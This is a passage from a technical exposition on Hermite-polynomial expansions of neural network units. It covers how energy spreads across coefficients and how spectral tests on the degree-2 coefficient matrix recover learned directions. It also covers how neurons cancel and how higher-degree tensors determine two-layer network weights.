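The link function's only nonzero coefficient is g₂ = 1. The rule gives a coefficient of 0.1² = 0.01 for each of the 100 functions h₂(xᵢ), and √2 · 0.1² ≈ 0.0141 for each of the 4,950 products xᵢxⱼ. Squaring these coefficients gives the energy, which is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 for the h₂(xᵢ) terms and 4,950 × 0.0002 = 0.99 for the products. The total is 1, and no single basis function has more than 0.02% of it.

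Counting non-zero coefficients is a poor measure of spread, because a coefficient of a billionth counts as much as a coefficient of 1. The participation ratio is better. If the energy shares are p₁, p₂, …, it is

PR = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …).

The participation ratio is exactly n for n equal shares, and close to 1 when one share is close to 1 and the rest are tiny. In the example, the squared shares sum to 100 × 0.0001² + 4,950 × 0.0002² = 0.000199. The participation ratio is the reciprocal of that sum, about 5,025, which is close to the total of 5,050 shares.

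Other directions give very different results with the same link function.

| Weights in w | Non-zero coefficients | Their sizes | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| one entry of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| four entries of 0.5 | 10 | four of 0.25, six of 0.354 | 9.1 |
| a hundred entries of 0.1 | 5,050 | 100 of 0.01, 4,950 of 0.0141 | 5,025 |

A learned direction seldom has equal weights. For a direction drawn uniformly at random, all 5,050 coefficients are non-zero, but the participation ratio is only about 600. Larger weights are multiplied together, so the energy is spread less evenly across the coefficients than across the weights.

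A short calculation gives the participation ratio at degree 2 for any unit vector w:

PR = 1/(2(Σwᵢ⁴)² − Σwᵢ⁸).

At degree 1 the shares are the wᵢ², so the participation ratio is n = 1/Σwᵢ⁴, which one can read as the effective number of inputs in the direction. When no single weight dominates, the ratio is about n²/2 at degree 2 and about n^m/m! at degree m. For a hundred equal weights, it rises from 100 at degree 1 to about 4.3 million at degree 4. Even a modest mixture of inputs spreads widely at high degree, although a direction along one axis has only one nonzero share at each degree.

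### The energies of a ReLU neuron

Most neurons put energy into many degrees at once. For the ReLU without a bias, *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) gives the sizes of the coefficients in closed form: g₀ = 1/√(2π), g₁ = 1/2, and for even m from 2 on,

|g_m| = (m − 3)!!/√(2π m!),

where k!! is the product k(k − 2)(k − 4)⋯ down to 1, and (−1)!! is 1. All odd coefficients from degree 3 up are zero, because max(0, t) is the sum of t/2 and the even function |t|/2. The signs of the even ones alternate from degree 2 on, as *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) shows, but they make no difference to the energies.

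The table gives these energies, the corresponding energies for a ReLU with bias −1, and the coefficients without a bias when a hundred inputs each have weight 0.1.

| Degree | Energy, no bias | Energy, bias −1 | Basis functions (d = 100) | Largest coefficient, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1592 | 0.0069 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0252 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0796 | 0.0293 | 5,050 | 0.0040 |
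| 3 | 0 | 0.0098 | 171,700 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 0 | 4,421,275 | 0.00004 |
| 5 and up | 0.0046 | 0.0042 | infinitely many | below 0.00004 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.0753 | | |

For a ReLU without a bias, degrees 0 to 2 hold almost 98% of the energy, so a quadratic function of one projection approximates it well in mean square, though not near the kink. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* gives a decay rate of m^(−5/4) for the coefficients, so the energy above degree m falls only like m^(−3/2), and doubling the highest degree cuts the mean squared error by a factor of about 2.8.

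A bias changes this balance. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the ReLU's coefficients for Gaussian inputs with any mean and variance. For a neuron max(0, t + b), the degree-2 and degree-3 coefficients are g₂ = φ(b)/√2 and g₃ = −bφ(b)/√6, where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian, so degree 3 is empty only when b = 0. With b = −1, the neuron is active only when its projection t exceeds 1, which happens for about 16% of inputs. Degree 3 then has 13% of the energy, and degree 4 has none.

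The length of the weight vector also affects the coefficients. For a ReLU without a bias, doubling the weights doubles every coefficient but does not change their shares of the energy. For a function such as tanh, which is nearly linear around zero, doubling the weights moves energy from degree 1 to higher degrees. Since w has length 1 by convention, the link function g includes the scale of the weights.

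Participation ratios are best computed one degree at a time. For the unbiased ReLU with a hundred equal weights, the energy at degree 2 is spread over more than 5,000 coefficients, but the ratio over the whole spectrum is below 10 because the constant alone has 32% of the energy. Leaving out the constant raises the ratio only to about 185, which mostly reflects the hundred linear coefficients.

### When the inputs are correlated

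Real inputs have unequal variances and correlations, so the weights in the rule are not the network's raw weights. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, work this out for Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Σ, as part of a study of how kernel regression learns from such data. Let the function be g(v·x), scaled so that v·x has variance 1. Whitening replaces x by z = Σ^(−1/2)x, and then

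v·x = w·z,  with w = Σ^(1/2)v.

The vector w has length 1, because |w|² = vᵀΣv is the variance of v·x. The coefficient rule therefore applies unchanged to w and z. If the whitening includes a further rotation Q, the direction becomes QΣ^(1/2)v.

Rizzi and colleagues take the principal components as the axes, with variances σ₁, σ₂, and so on. Then wᵢ² = σᵢvᵢ², and their Theorem 4 gives

c_β = g_m · √(m!/β!) · (√σ₁ v₁)^{β₁} ⋯ (√σ_d v_d)^{β_d}.

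Each probability on the die, wᵢ², is the fraction of the projection's variance that comes from component i. A weight of 5 on a component with variance 0.01 contributes as much variance as a weight of 0.5 on a component with variance 1. In the earlier example of two inputs with correlation 0.8, the principal components account for 90% and 10% of the variance of x₁, which is why h₂(x₁) had PCA energies of 0.9², 0.1² and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1.

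Rizzi and colleagues then let the variances follow a power law, σᵢ proportional to i^(−α), with a total of 1. Image data roughly follow this pattern, with most of the variance in a few components and the rest in a long tail. At α = 0 all components have equal variance, and the variances fall more steeply as α increases. They consider three sorts of direction.

A localized direction lies along a single principal component. Then w has one nonzero entry, equal to 1, and each degree m has one nonzero coefficient, equal to g_m, for any α. Which component the direction lies along does not affect the participation ratio, but it strongly affects how much data kernel regression needs.

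In the power-law case the raw weights fall off too, with vᵢ proportional to i^(−γ/2). The two decays combine, and wᵢ² is proportional to i^(−(α+γ)). With 100 components, every one of the 5,050 coefficients at degree 2 is non-zero, but the effective number varies enormously:

| α + γ | Effective number at degree 1 | Effective number at degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5,025 |
| 1 | 16 | 170 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

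When α + γ is above 1, the sum of i^(−(α+γ)) converges, so the first few components keep a fixed fraction of the energy however many inputs there are. The share of any given component shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows if α + γ is below 1. A network on data with steeply falling variances can therefore have a fairly compact spectrum in the principal components even if its raw weights are spread evenly over them.

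For this case Rizzi and colleagues simplify the rule by replacing √(m!/β!) with √(m!), which is exact when all m indices differ. In the example with a hundred equal weights, this has little effect at degree 2, where the simplified coefficients give a total energy of 1.01 instead of 1. At α + γ = 2 the total is 1.40, because the approximation overstates the squares (hₓ₂-type terms), which have 40% of the energy.

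The delocalized direction has independent Gaussian entries in v, so its raw weights are equally large on average across the principal components. Any unevenness in the average energies comes from the data. On average wᵢ² equals σᵢ, and the energies fall off as in the power-law case with γ = 0. At α = 1 and d = 100, the first ten components supply about 56% of the projection's variance on average, although their raw weights are no larger than the rest. Energies averaged over many directions are smoother than those of any single direction. At α = 0, the average energies match those of equal weights, which give a participation ratio of 5,025 at degree 2, while a single random direction typically has a ratio of about 600.

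## Telling a spread-out feature from noise

Suppose someone has black-box access to h₂(w·x), where w has a hundred weights of 0.1. They estimate all 5,050 degree-2 coefficients from its outputs on 2,500 standard Gaussian inputs. The true coefficients are 0.01 for each h₂(xᵢ) and 0.0141 for each product xᵢxⱼ. The samples contain plenty of information about w, but the usual ways of reading a spectrum don't recover it.

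### Testing coefficients one at a time

The output has mean square 1, so each estimate has a standard error of about 1/√2,500 = 0.02, which is larger than every true coefficient. At the conventional 5% level, about 11% of the products pass a test for being non-zero, compared with 5% if the output had nothing to do with the inputs. With 5,050 tests, keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a stricter threshold of about 4.4 standard errors. On average, about 0.5 products then pass. Getting half of them over the threshold would take almost 100,000 samples.

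Adding up the squared estimates doesn't help much either. Each square contains 0.0004 of sampling error on average, and 5,050 of them add 2.02, so the measured energy comes out near 3 when the true energy is 1. We can fix this by splitting the samples into two halves, multiplying each coefficient's estimates from the two halves, and adding up the products. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero and the expected sum is the true energy. An output unrelated to the inputs would give 0 ± 0.06. A value near 1 is therefore clear evidence that the function has a degree-2 part, but it doesn't show what that part looks like.

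### Keeping the largest coefficients

In the example, the 100 largest coefficients hold 2% of the energy, so keeping only those leaves a truncation error (the share of energy in the dropped terms) of 98%. Capturing 50% of the energy takes 2,500 coefficients, and capturing 90% takes 4,500.

Those figures assume exact coefficients. When the coefficients are estimated from 2,500 samples, the 100 largest estimates are mostly the ones with the largest upward errors. They average about 0.063, more than four times the true size. An approximation built from them has a mean squared error of about 1.2, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

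### Reading interactions from Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of a function of independent inputs among sets of inputs. The first-order index of input i is the share of variance from the part of the function that depends on xᵢ alone. The index of a pair is the share from the part that depends on the two inputs jointly, after removing what each contributes alone. The total index of input i is the share from all parts that involve xᵢ. Corona Guevara and Hu (2026), in *Structured Neural Chaos*, explain how to compute these indices from an orthonormal expansion. The first-order or pair index is the total energy of the basis functions that involve exactly those inputs, divided by the variance. The total index is calculated the same way, but includes every basis function that involves input i.

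In the example, each input has a first-order index of 0.0001 and each pair has an index of 0.0002, so single inputs explain 1% of the variance and pairs explain 99%. The network produces these thousands of pairwise interactions by computing one number, w·x, and applying h₂ to it. In learned coordinates, the first axis alone explains 100% of the variance.

Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, study this effect for functions of a few projections. The mean dimension is the average number of inputs in a term, weighted by the term's variance. It is 1.99 in the example and 1 in learned coordinates. If the link function's slope never exceeds C in absolute value and its variance is σ², the mean dimension is at most C²/σ², however many inputs there are. For a ReLU without a bias, this bound is 2.9. A link function with a jump has no such limit. For sign(w·x) with equal weights,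 each input's total index is half the mean squared change in the output when that input is redrawn. These indices sum to a mean dimension of 9 for a hundred inputs and 90 for ten thousand, even though the unit uses only one projection.

The Sobol indices are still correct. The output does depend on every pair of inputs, because the effect of raising xᵢ changes with xⱼ. The mixed second derivative is √2wᵢwⱼ = 0.0141 for each of the 4,950 pairs. Knowing the value of one input also gives almost no information about the output. But these are statements about the inputs, and it is a mistake to treat them as statements about how the network computes.

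When people can adjust the inputs separately, the statement about the inputs may be all they need. *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) varied the brightness and rotation of a car emblem and computed Sobol indices for a classifier used in BMW's factories. The index was 0.229 for brightness alone, 0.368 for rotation alone, and 0.403 for their interaction. An engineer can conclude that testing lighting and angle separately would miss a lot, without knowing whether the network combines them into one internal quantity.

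### Testing all the coefficients together

The degree-2 coefficient matrix from the previous section can be written as a single average,

M = E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)]/√2,

where I is the identity matrix. Since M = g₂wwᵀ for a function of one projection, w is an eigenvector with eigenvalue g₂, which is 1 in the example, and every direction at right angles to w has eigenvalue 0. All 10,000 entries of M equal 0.01, too small to detect one by one, but wᵀMw adds them all up with the right signs and gets 1.

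Sampling errors don't add up in this way. Each off-diagonal entry is a coefficient divided by √2, so its error is 0.02/√2 = 0.0141. If the errors are independent across entries and have standard deviation s, the eigenvalues of a large symmetric d × d matrix of them fill the range from −2σ to 2σ, where σ = s√d. Here σ = 0.141, so the noise eigenvalues lie roughly between −0.28 and 0.28. The diagonal errors are larger, at 0.02, but there are too few of them to matter.

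What happens when such a matrix is added to θwwᵀ is a standard result in random matrix theory. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, derive it from a general theorem, and Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models*, state it in the form used here. For positive θ above σ, as the matrix grows,

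largest eigenvalue → θ + σ²/θ,  (ŵ·w)² → 1 − σ²/θ²,

where ŵ is the eigenvector of length 1 that belongs to the largest eigenvalue. The squared overlap (ŵ·w)² is 1 if ŵ recovers the direction exactly, and about 1/d if ŵ is random. When θ is below σ, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise and the overlap goes to zero. In the example θ = 1 and σ² = 0.02, so the largest eigenvalue is about 1.02 and the squared overlap about 0.98. The same 2,500 samples that could not establish a single coefficient are enough to recover almost the whole direction.

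In general σ² = d·E[f²]/(2N), so the direction becomes detectable when N exceeds d·E[f²]/(2g₂²). This number of samples is proportional to d, whereas testing the coefficients one at a time requires a number proportional to d² when the weights are equal. Subtracting the mean of the output first reduces E[f²] and requires no extra samples. With the mean subtracted, a ReLU with no bias, a hundred inputs and 2,500 samples should give a largest eigenvalue of about 0.31, compared with a noise edge of 0.17.

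The test uses a statistical method called principal Hessian directions, which Bruna and Hsu trace to 1992. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of M, since M is the average matrix of second derivatives of f, divided by √2.

### How good is the approximation?

The errors are not independent, because each sample contributes f(x)(xxᵀ − I) to every entry. f(x) is largest when w·x is far from zero, so the errors are larger along w than in other directions. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, stress that the signal enters through this dependence rather than as a separate term added to independent noise.

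Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli (2025), in *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models*, derive exact limits that account for the dependence when N and d grow in proportion. They assume bounded outputs, which h₂ doesn't have, so their equations are only a guide here. The equations give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.1 and a squared overlap of about 0.90. The noise reaches roughly 0.4 rather than 0.28, because a few samples have very large outputs, but the direction still stands out clearly. Lu and Li (2017), in *Phase Transitions of Spectral Initialization for High-Dimensional Nonconvex Estimation*, found in simulations that similar formulas for a single direction were accurate even at moderate dimensions, which suggests that a hundred inputs may be enough for limits of this kind.

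### The same magnitudes with random signs

Randomizing the signs of the 5,050 coefficients while keeping their sizes gives another exact quadratic function of the hundred inputs. Its degree-2 energy is still 1, its participation ratio is still 5,025, and its Sobol indices are unchanged. But the matrix now has entries of ±0.01 with no pattern, so σ = √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the eigenvalues fill the range from about −0.2 to 0.2. The best single direction captures at most about 0.2² = 4% of the energy. There is no direction to find, and nothing computed from the magnitudes alone could distinguish this function from the original.

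A spread-out feature differs from noise in the pattern of its signs. If the matrix comes from one direction and g₂ is positive, the sign of entry (i, j) is the sign of wᵢ times the sign of wⱼ. The product of entries (i, j), (j, k) and (i, k) then contains each weight twice, so it is positive for any three inputs. With random signs, half of these products are negative. Of the 2^5050 possible sign patterns, only 2^100 can come from a single direction.

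The table compares the two functions with pure noise, meaning an output with a mean square of 1 that is unrelated to the inputs. The last two rows use the independent-error approximation.

| | One direction | Random signs | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True degree-2 energy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True participation ratio | 5,025 | 5,025 | undefined |
| Eigenvalues of the true matrix | one at 1, the rest 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | all 0 |
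| Largest eigenvalue from 2,500 samples | 1.02 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Coefficient of h₂(ŵ·x) on fresh samples | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0 |

Random sign flips can also be used to test estimated coefficients. The test flips the signs many times and checks whether the real matrix has a larger top eigenvalue than the flipped ones, which would reach about 0.35 in the example. The test loses power when w is concentrated on a few inputs. If w has a single non-zero entry, flipping can only turn the eigenvalue 1 into −1, but the coefficient is then large enough to see without a matrix. When w is somewhere between evenly spread and concentrated on one input, the flipped entries have different variances, and the simple 2σ edge no longer applies. *Outlier eigenvalues and eigenvectors of generalized Wigner matrices with finite-rank perturbations* (2026) treats noise matrices with unequal variances, but it is easier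 to compute the flipped eigenvalues directly.

### Controls

The most useful control is to randomly reassign the outputs to the inputs, recompute M, and repeat. This shuffling keeps the distribution of the outputs, including the rare large ones, but breaks any link with the inputs. It also gives nearly the right noise range even though the errors are dependent, because the output of a single-index function is already independent of a Gaussian input in directions at right angles to w, as it is after shuffling. If the outputs had no link with the inputs, the real top eigenvalue would be larger than those of all 100 shuffles with probability 1/101.

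Shuffling doesn't expose the false coefficients that non-Gaussian inputs can produce. In the earlier example of images with varying contrast, a function of one coordinate seemed to have coefficients on the other 99. Shuffling removes those false coefficients along with the real ones, so with enough samples both would look significant compared with the shuffled data. The correction for overlapping polynomials therefore has to come before the shuffling test.

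The eigenvalue test shows that a direction exists, but only a comparison with an untrained network of the same layout, run on the same inputs, can show that training put it there. A single neuron with random weights already passes the test, because its output is a function of one projection. For the output of a whole network, the contrast between trained and untrained can be much sharper. If an untrained network adds up many neurons h₂(wₖ·x) with random directions and random output signs, scaled to mean square 1, its matrix looks much like the random-sign matrix, with eigenvalues between about −0.2 and 0.2 for a hundred inputs. An eigenvalue near 1 after training would then be good evidence that the network had learned a direction.

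The third control is to re-estimate the coefficient on fresh samples. The largest eigenvalue is biased upwards because ŵ is chosen to maximise it on the original samples. With ŵ fixed, the average of f(x)h₂(ŵ·x) over new inputs estimates a single coefficient without this bias. For pure noise, the estimate falls from 0.28 to about zero. For the real direction, it stays near 0.98, or 0.90 allowing for the dependent errors, with a standard error of about 0.07 from another 2,500 samples.

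### When degree 2 is empty

If g₂ = 0, the true matrix M is zero, so no eigenvalue will stand out from the noise, however many samples are used. This happens for every odd link function, such as the sign function or tanh without a bias.

Degree 1 is then the first place to look, because its coefficients form the vector E[f(x)x] = g₁w, which points along w. For sign(w·x), degree 1 holds 64% of the energy. With a hundred inputs, estimating this vector from 2,500 samples gives a squared overlap with w of about 0.94.

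Some link functions have zero coefficients at degrees 1 and 2. Bruna and Hsu give the example t³ − 3t, which is h₃ up to scale, and suggest transforming the outputs before computing M. Squaring makes the eigenvalue test work again in this case, because h₃(t)² has a degree-2 coefficient of 3√2, which accounts for about 20% of its variance. Squared outputs are sometimes very large, so it makes sense to cap them. Kovačević and colleagues work out which bounded transformation needs the fewest samples for a given link function. No transformation makes the degree-2 test work for sign(w·x), because its output is always ±1, and any function of such an output is a rescaled copy of it plus a constant.

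The generative exponent, k, is the lowest degree at which some transformation of the output has a non-zero coefficient. Bruna and Hsu report that when k is 2 or more, on the order of d^(k/2) samples are enough. When k is 3 or more, one can work with the coefficient tensor of degree k. At degree 3, for example, one can reshape the d × d × d array into a d × d² matrix and look for w as the matrix's leading singular vector. Joshi and colleagues use a version based on spherical harmonics that needs the same order of samples. If the network's gradients are available, these methods are unnecessary, because the gradient of g(w·x) is g′(w·x)w, which points along w whatever the value of g₂.

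## Functions of several learned directions

The layers of a trained network usually learn many directions at once. A function of r directions has the multi-index form f(x) = g(Lx), and we can take the r rows of L to be orthonormal because g can absorb any other choice. The function's coefficients across all degrees always determine the subspace that the directions span, but they determine the directions themselves only in some cases.

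### The coefficient rule for a subspace

Let G be the coefficient tensor of g at degree m, computed in the r variables z = Lx. The coefficient tensor of f at the same degree is

C[i₁, …, i_m] = Σ G[a₁, …, a_m] · L[a₁, i₁] ⋯ L[a_m, i_m],

where each a runs from 1 to r. For r = 1 the sum has a single term, g_m times a product of m weights. At degree 2 the rule is a matrix product, C = LᵀGL.

This is because C lies in the m-th tensor power of the index subspace at every degree m, as *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* proves. Let P be the projection onto the index subspace. A standard Gaussian x splits into two independent parts, Px and x − Px, and f depends only on Px. Averaging a Hermite polynomial over x − Px removes everything that involves directions outside the subspace, so applying P to every index of C leaves C unchanged.

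For example, with a hundred inputs, let u have weight 0.1 on every input, and let v have weight 0.1 on the first fifty and −0.1 on the last fifty. The function f(x) = (u·x)(v·x) is a single basis function in the learned coordinates, but it has 2,550 non-zero coefficients in the input coordinates. Each h₂(xᵢ) has a coefficient of ±0.0141, and each product of two inputs from the same half has a coefficient of ±0.02. Products that take one input from each half have coefficient zero because their contributions cancel.

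The number of terms up to degree 4 falls from C(104, 4) = 4,598,126 for a hundred inputs to C(7, 4) = 35 for three learned coordinates. Recording the subspace takes another r(d − r) numbers.

| Learned directions r | Terms up to degree 2 | Terms up to degree 4 | Numbers for the subspace (d = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 99 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 196 |
| 3 | 10 | 35 | 291 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 | 900 |
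| 50 | 1,326 | 316,251 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 | 0 |

With three directions, 326 numbers replace 4.6 million. Even with fifty directions, half the number of inputs, only 7% of the terms remain.

Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation*, give the multiclass linear classifier as an example of a multi-index function. It computes a weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. The result depends only on differences between the sums, so a linear classifier for the ten digits has at most nine learned directions, however many pixels the images have. A polynomial expansion up to degree 4 has 715 terms in nine directions, compared with 15.9 billion in 784 pixels.

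A single degree can miss part of the subspace. If f(x) = u·x + h₂(v·x), degree 1 contains only u and degree 2 contains only v. Bruna and Hsu's condition for degree 2 to be enough is that the average matrix of second derivatives of g is invertible. Degree 2 is also enough for a function that equals 1 inside a symmetric convex region of the index subspace and 0 outside. Restricting a Gaussian to such a region lowers its variance in every direction of the subspace and leaves the variance in the other directions unchanged, so the degree-2 matrix has r negative eigenvalues and the rest are zero.

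### One plane, several pairs of directions

Take u and v from the example and let p = (u + v)/√2 and q = (u − v)/√2. Multiplying out the squares gives

(u·x)(v·x) = ½[(p·x)² − (q·x)²].

The degree-2 matrix is (uvᵀ + vuᵀ)/√2, which equals (ppᵀ − qqᵀ)/√2. Its eigenvectors are p and q, with eigenvalues 0.71 and −0.71. An eigendecomposition therefore returns p and q, even if the network computes u·x and v·x and multiplies them.

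The two pairs suggest different explanations. The direction p has weight 0.141 on the first fifty inputs and zero on the rest, while q has zero on the first fifty and 0.141 on the rest. In terms of u and v, the unit multiplies the total of all the inputs by the difference between the totals of the two halves. In terms of p and q, it squares the total of each half and subtracts one square from the other. These are the same function, so no number of samples can distinguish the two explanations, and one would have to look at the weights.

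Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are at right angles, but a network's weight vectors need not be. The vectors 1.25p + 0.75q and 0.75p + 1.25q are only 28 degrees apart, and the squares of their dot products with x differ by (p·x)² − (q·x)². A network with two squaring units could compute this difference using either these vectors or p and q.

If two eigenvalues are equal, even the eigendecomposition does not determine a unique pair of directions. The function h₂(u·x) + h₂(v·x) depends only on the length of the projection of x onto the plane of u and v, so it equals h₂(p·x) + h₂(q·x) for every orthonormal pair p, q in that plane. The same ambiguity occurs at degree 2 for a function that equals 1 when |u·x| and |v·x| are both below 1, and 0 otherwise. In the plane, the region where it equals 1 is a square with sides perpendicular to u and v, but the degree-2 matrix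 has the eigenvalue −0.23 twice and does not determine where the corners are. In all these cases the matrix gives the right plane.

### Two-layer networks as sums of powers

Many networks have more structure than a general link function. A two-layer network with K hidden neurons computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where we can again take each wᵢ to have length 1. Coefficients are averages, so the coefficients of a sum are the sums of the coefficients. Write w^{⊗m} for the m-th power of w, the array whose entries are all the products of m weights. Each neuron is a function of one direction, so the network's coefficient tensor at degree m is

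C_m = Σᵢ aᵢ g_m(bᵢ) wᵢ^{⊗m}.

The factor g_m(b) is the coefficient of σ(t + b) on h_m(t), and it doesn't depend on the direction.

For a ReLU without a bias, *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2023) finds this factor by integrating by parts twice. The second derivative of the ReLU is zero except for a unit spike at the kink, so the integral reduces to the value of a Hermite polynomial at that one point. A bias b moves the kink to t = −b. For m ≥ 2 this gives

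g_m(b) = (−1)^m h_{m−2}(b) φ(b)/√(m(m − 1)),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, derive the same formula with a different normalisation. Some biases make a neuron's term vanish at a particular degree.

| Degree | Factor g_m(b) | Biases at which it is zero |
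|---|---|---|
| 2 | φ(b)/√2 | none |
| 3 | −bφ(b)/√6 | 0 |
| 4 | (b² − 1)φ(b)/√24 | ±1 |
| 5 | −(b³ − 3b)φ(b)/√120 | 0, ±1.73 |
| 6 | (b⁴ − 6b² + 3)φ(b)/√720 | ±0.74, ±2.33 |

Awasthi and colleagues prove that no bias appears in two consecutive rows of the table, however far it continues, so a ReLU that is missing at one degree is present at the next.

A neuron's contribution above degree 1 may be too faint to measure, because φ(b) shrinks very quickly as the bias b moves away from zero. A neuron with bias 3 is active for 99.9% of inputs, so it is almost linear. Its factor is 0.999 at degree 1 and only 0.003 at degree 2. If a network has several such neurons, the data show little more than the weighted sum of their directions. A neuron with bias −3 is almost always off, so it contributes little at any degree.

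### How neurons cancel

The contributions of different neurons can cancel at one degree and add up at another. The simplest case is a pair of unbiased ReLUs with opposite directions w and −w. The m-th tensor power of −w is (−1)^m w^{⊗m}, so if both output weights are 1, the odd degrees cancel and the sum is |w·x|. If the output weights are 1 and −1, the even degrees cancel and the result is the linear function w·x.

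With biases, neurons that share a direction can cancel each other at some degrees. If one neuron has bias 1 and output weight 1, and the other has bias −1 and output weight −1, their degree-2 terms cancel because both have the same factor at that degree. At degree 3 the factors have opposite signs, so the terms add. The two neurons together compute a ramp that rises from 0 to 2 and then stays flat, and apart from its mean it has only odd degrees.

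Neurons with different directions can also cancel, since uuᵀ + vvᵀ = ppᵀ + qqᵀ. Consider

f(x) = |u·x| + |v·x| − |p·x| − |q·x|,

which takes eight ReLUs. The constants cancel, there are no odd degrees, and the degree-2 matrix is zero. The first non-zero coefficients are at degree 4, which holds 45% of the energy. Each of the four absolute values has mean square 1, while f has mean square 0.117. The eigenvalue test at degree 2 would therefore find nothing.

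This can go on to higher degrees. In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) construct a sum of 2k ReLUs in the plane whose first k − 1 moments vanish exactly. The eight-neuron example has the same number of neurons as this construction with k = 4. They then place the plane at random in a space of d dimensions and consider algorithms that can use only noisy averages of the output times a chosen function, which is the kind of average used to estimate a coefficient. They prove that these algorithms need either averages of accuracy about d^(−k), up to a constant in the exponent, or an enormous number of averages.

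*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) uses another sum, with one ReLU for each of the 2^k directions (±1, …, ±1)/√k, weighted by the product of its k signs. In the weighted sum of the directions' tensor powers, an entry is nonzero only if each of the k inputs occurs in it an odd number of times. The other entries cancel for the same reason that Walsh functions are orthogonal. Every entry below degree k is therefore zero. With k = 4, the network has sixteen neurons, and its only degree-4 term is x₁x₂x₃x₄.

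Cancellation has limits. If the directions are linearly independent, so are their m-th powers at every degree, and neurons can't cancel each other. More generally, Awasthi and colleagues use a result on products of this kind which implies that any m + 1 directions have linearly independent m-th powers if no two are parallel. Complete cancellation at degree m therefore requires at least m + 2 different lines, if every factor is non-zero. The eight-neuron example uses four lines, the minimum for degree 2. In *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023) show that for k unbiased ReLUs, the degrees up to a constant multiple of k always contain enough information to learn the function.

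If the output weights are all positive, every neuron adds a positive multiple of wᵢwᵢᵀ to the degree-2 coefficient matrix, whatever its bias. These terms can't cancel, so the columns of the matrix span the whole index subspace. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this for unbiased ReLUs to reduce a problem from d dimensions to k. The output weights of a hidden layer inside a trained network rarely all have the same sign, so its degree-2 terms can cancel, and finding that they sum to zero is only weak evidence that the layer has learned nothing.

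### When the tensors fix the directions

At degree 2, one set of squares can replace another. From degree 3 on, the sum-of-powers form can have a unique solution. Awasthi and colleagues state the condition for Jennrich's algorithm, a standard method for splitting up a three-index array. Let

T = Σᵢ rᵢ ⊗ sᵢ ⊗ tᵢ

be a sum of K terms, where the entries of each term are products of one entry from each of its three vectors. If the rᵢ are linearly independent, the sᵢ are linearly independent, and no two of the tᵢ are parallel, then these K terms are the only K terms with that sum, apart from their order.

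In a two-layer network, the three vectors in each degree-3 term are all multiples of the same wᵢ. The degree-3 part therefore determines the directions, up to sign, if they are linearly independent and every coefficient cᵢ = aᵢg₃(bᵢ) is non-zero. The directions need not be at right angles.

To see why, multiply the tensor by a vector y along its last index and add up. The result is the matrix

Σᵢ cᵢ (wᵢ·y) wᵢwᵢᵀ.

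A different vector y′ gives another matrix with the same wᵢ but different factors. Within the index subspace, the product of the first matrix and the inverse of the second has the wᵢ as eigenvectors, with eigenvalues (wᵢ·y)/(wᵢ·y′). These eigenvalues are all different for random y and y′, so the eigenvectors are unique up to scale. This method needs two matrices, and a degree-2 tensor supplies only one.

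The sums h₂(u·x) + h₂(v·x) and h₂(p·x) + h₂(q·x) are the same function, but the corresponding sums at degree 3 differ. In the coordinates u·x and v·x, h₃(u·x) + h₃(v·x) has two coefficients of 1, while h₃(p·x) + h₃(q·x) has a coefficient of 0.71 on h₃(u·x) and 1.22 on h₁(u·x)h₂(v·x).

Unbiased ReLUs have no degree-3 term, so their directions must come from degree 4. One can reshape the degree-4 tensor into a d × d × d² array, and the same condition applies. Neurons with bias 1 or −1 have a degree-3 term but no degree-4 term, so the two degrees together cover every ReLU. Once the directions are known, the ratio of a neuron's degree-3 coefficient to its degree-2 coefficient is −b/√3, which gives the bias. The size of the degree-2 coefficient then gives the output weight, and degree 1 determines the signs. Awasthi and colleagues prove that if the directions are linearly independent and the output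 weights are non-zero, the exact coefficients up to degree 4 determine every weight and bias of the network, apart from the order of the neurons.

All of this depends on the function being a sum of one-direction functions. The product (u·x)(v·x) has no coefficients above degree 2, so looking at higher degrees doesn't help. A general link function can have a degree-3 tensor that is not a sum of r powers. The higher-order singular value decomposition still finds a basis for the subspace and a smaller tensor within it. But as *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) notes, its vectors are unique only up to rotation, so it gives the subspace but not the neurons.

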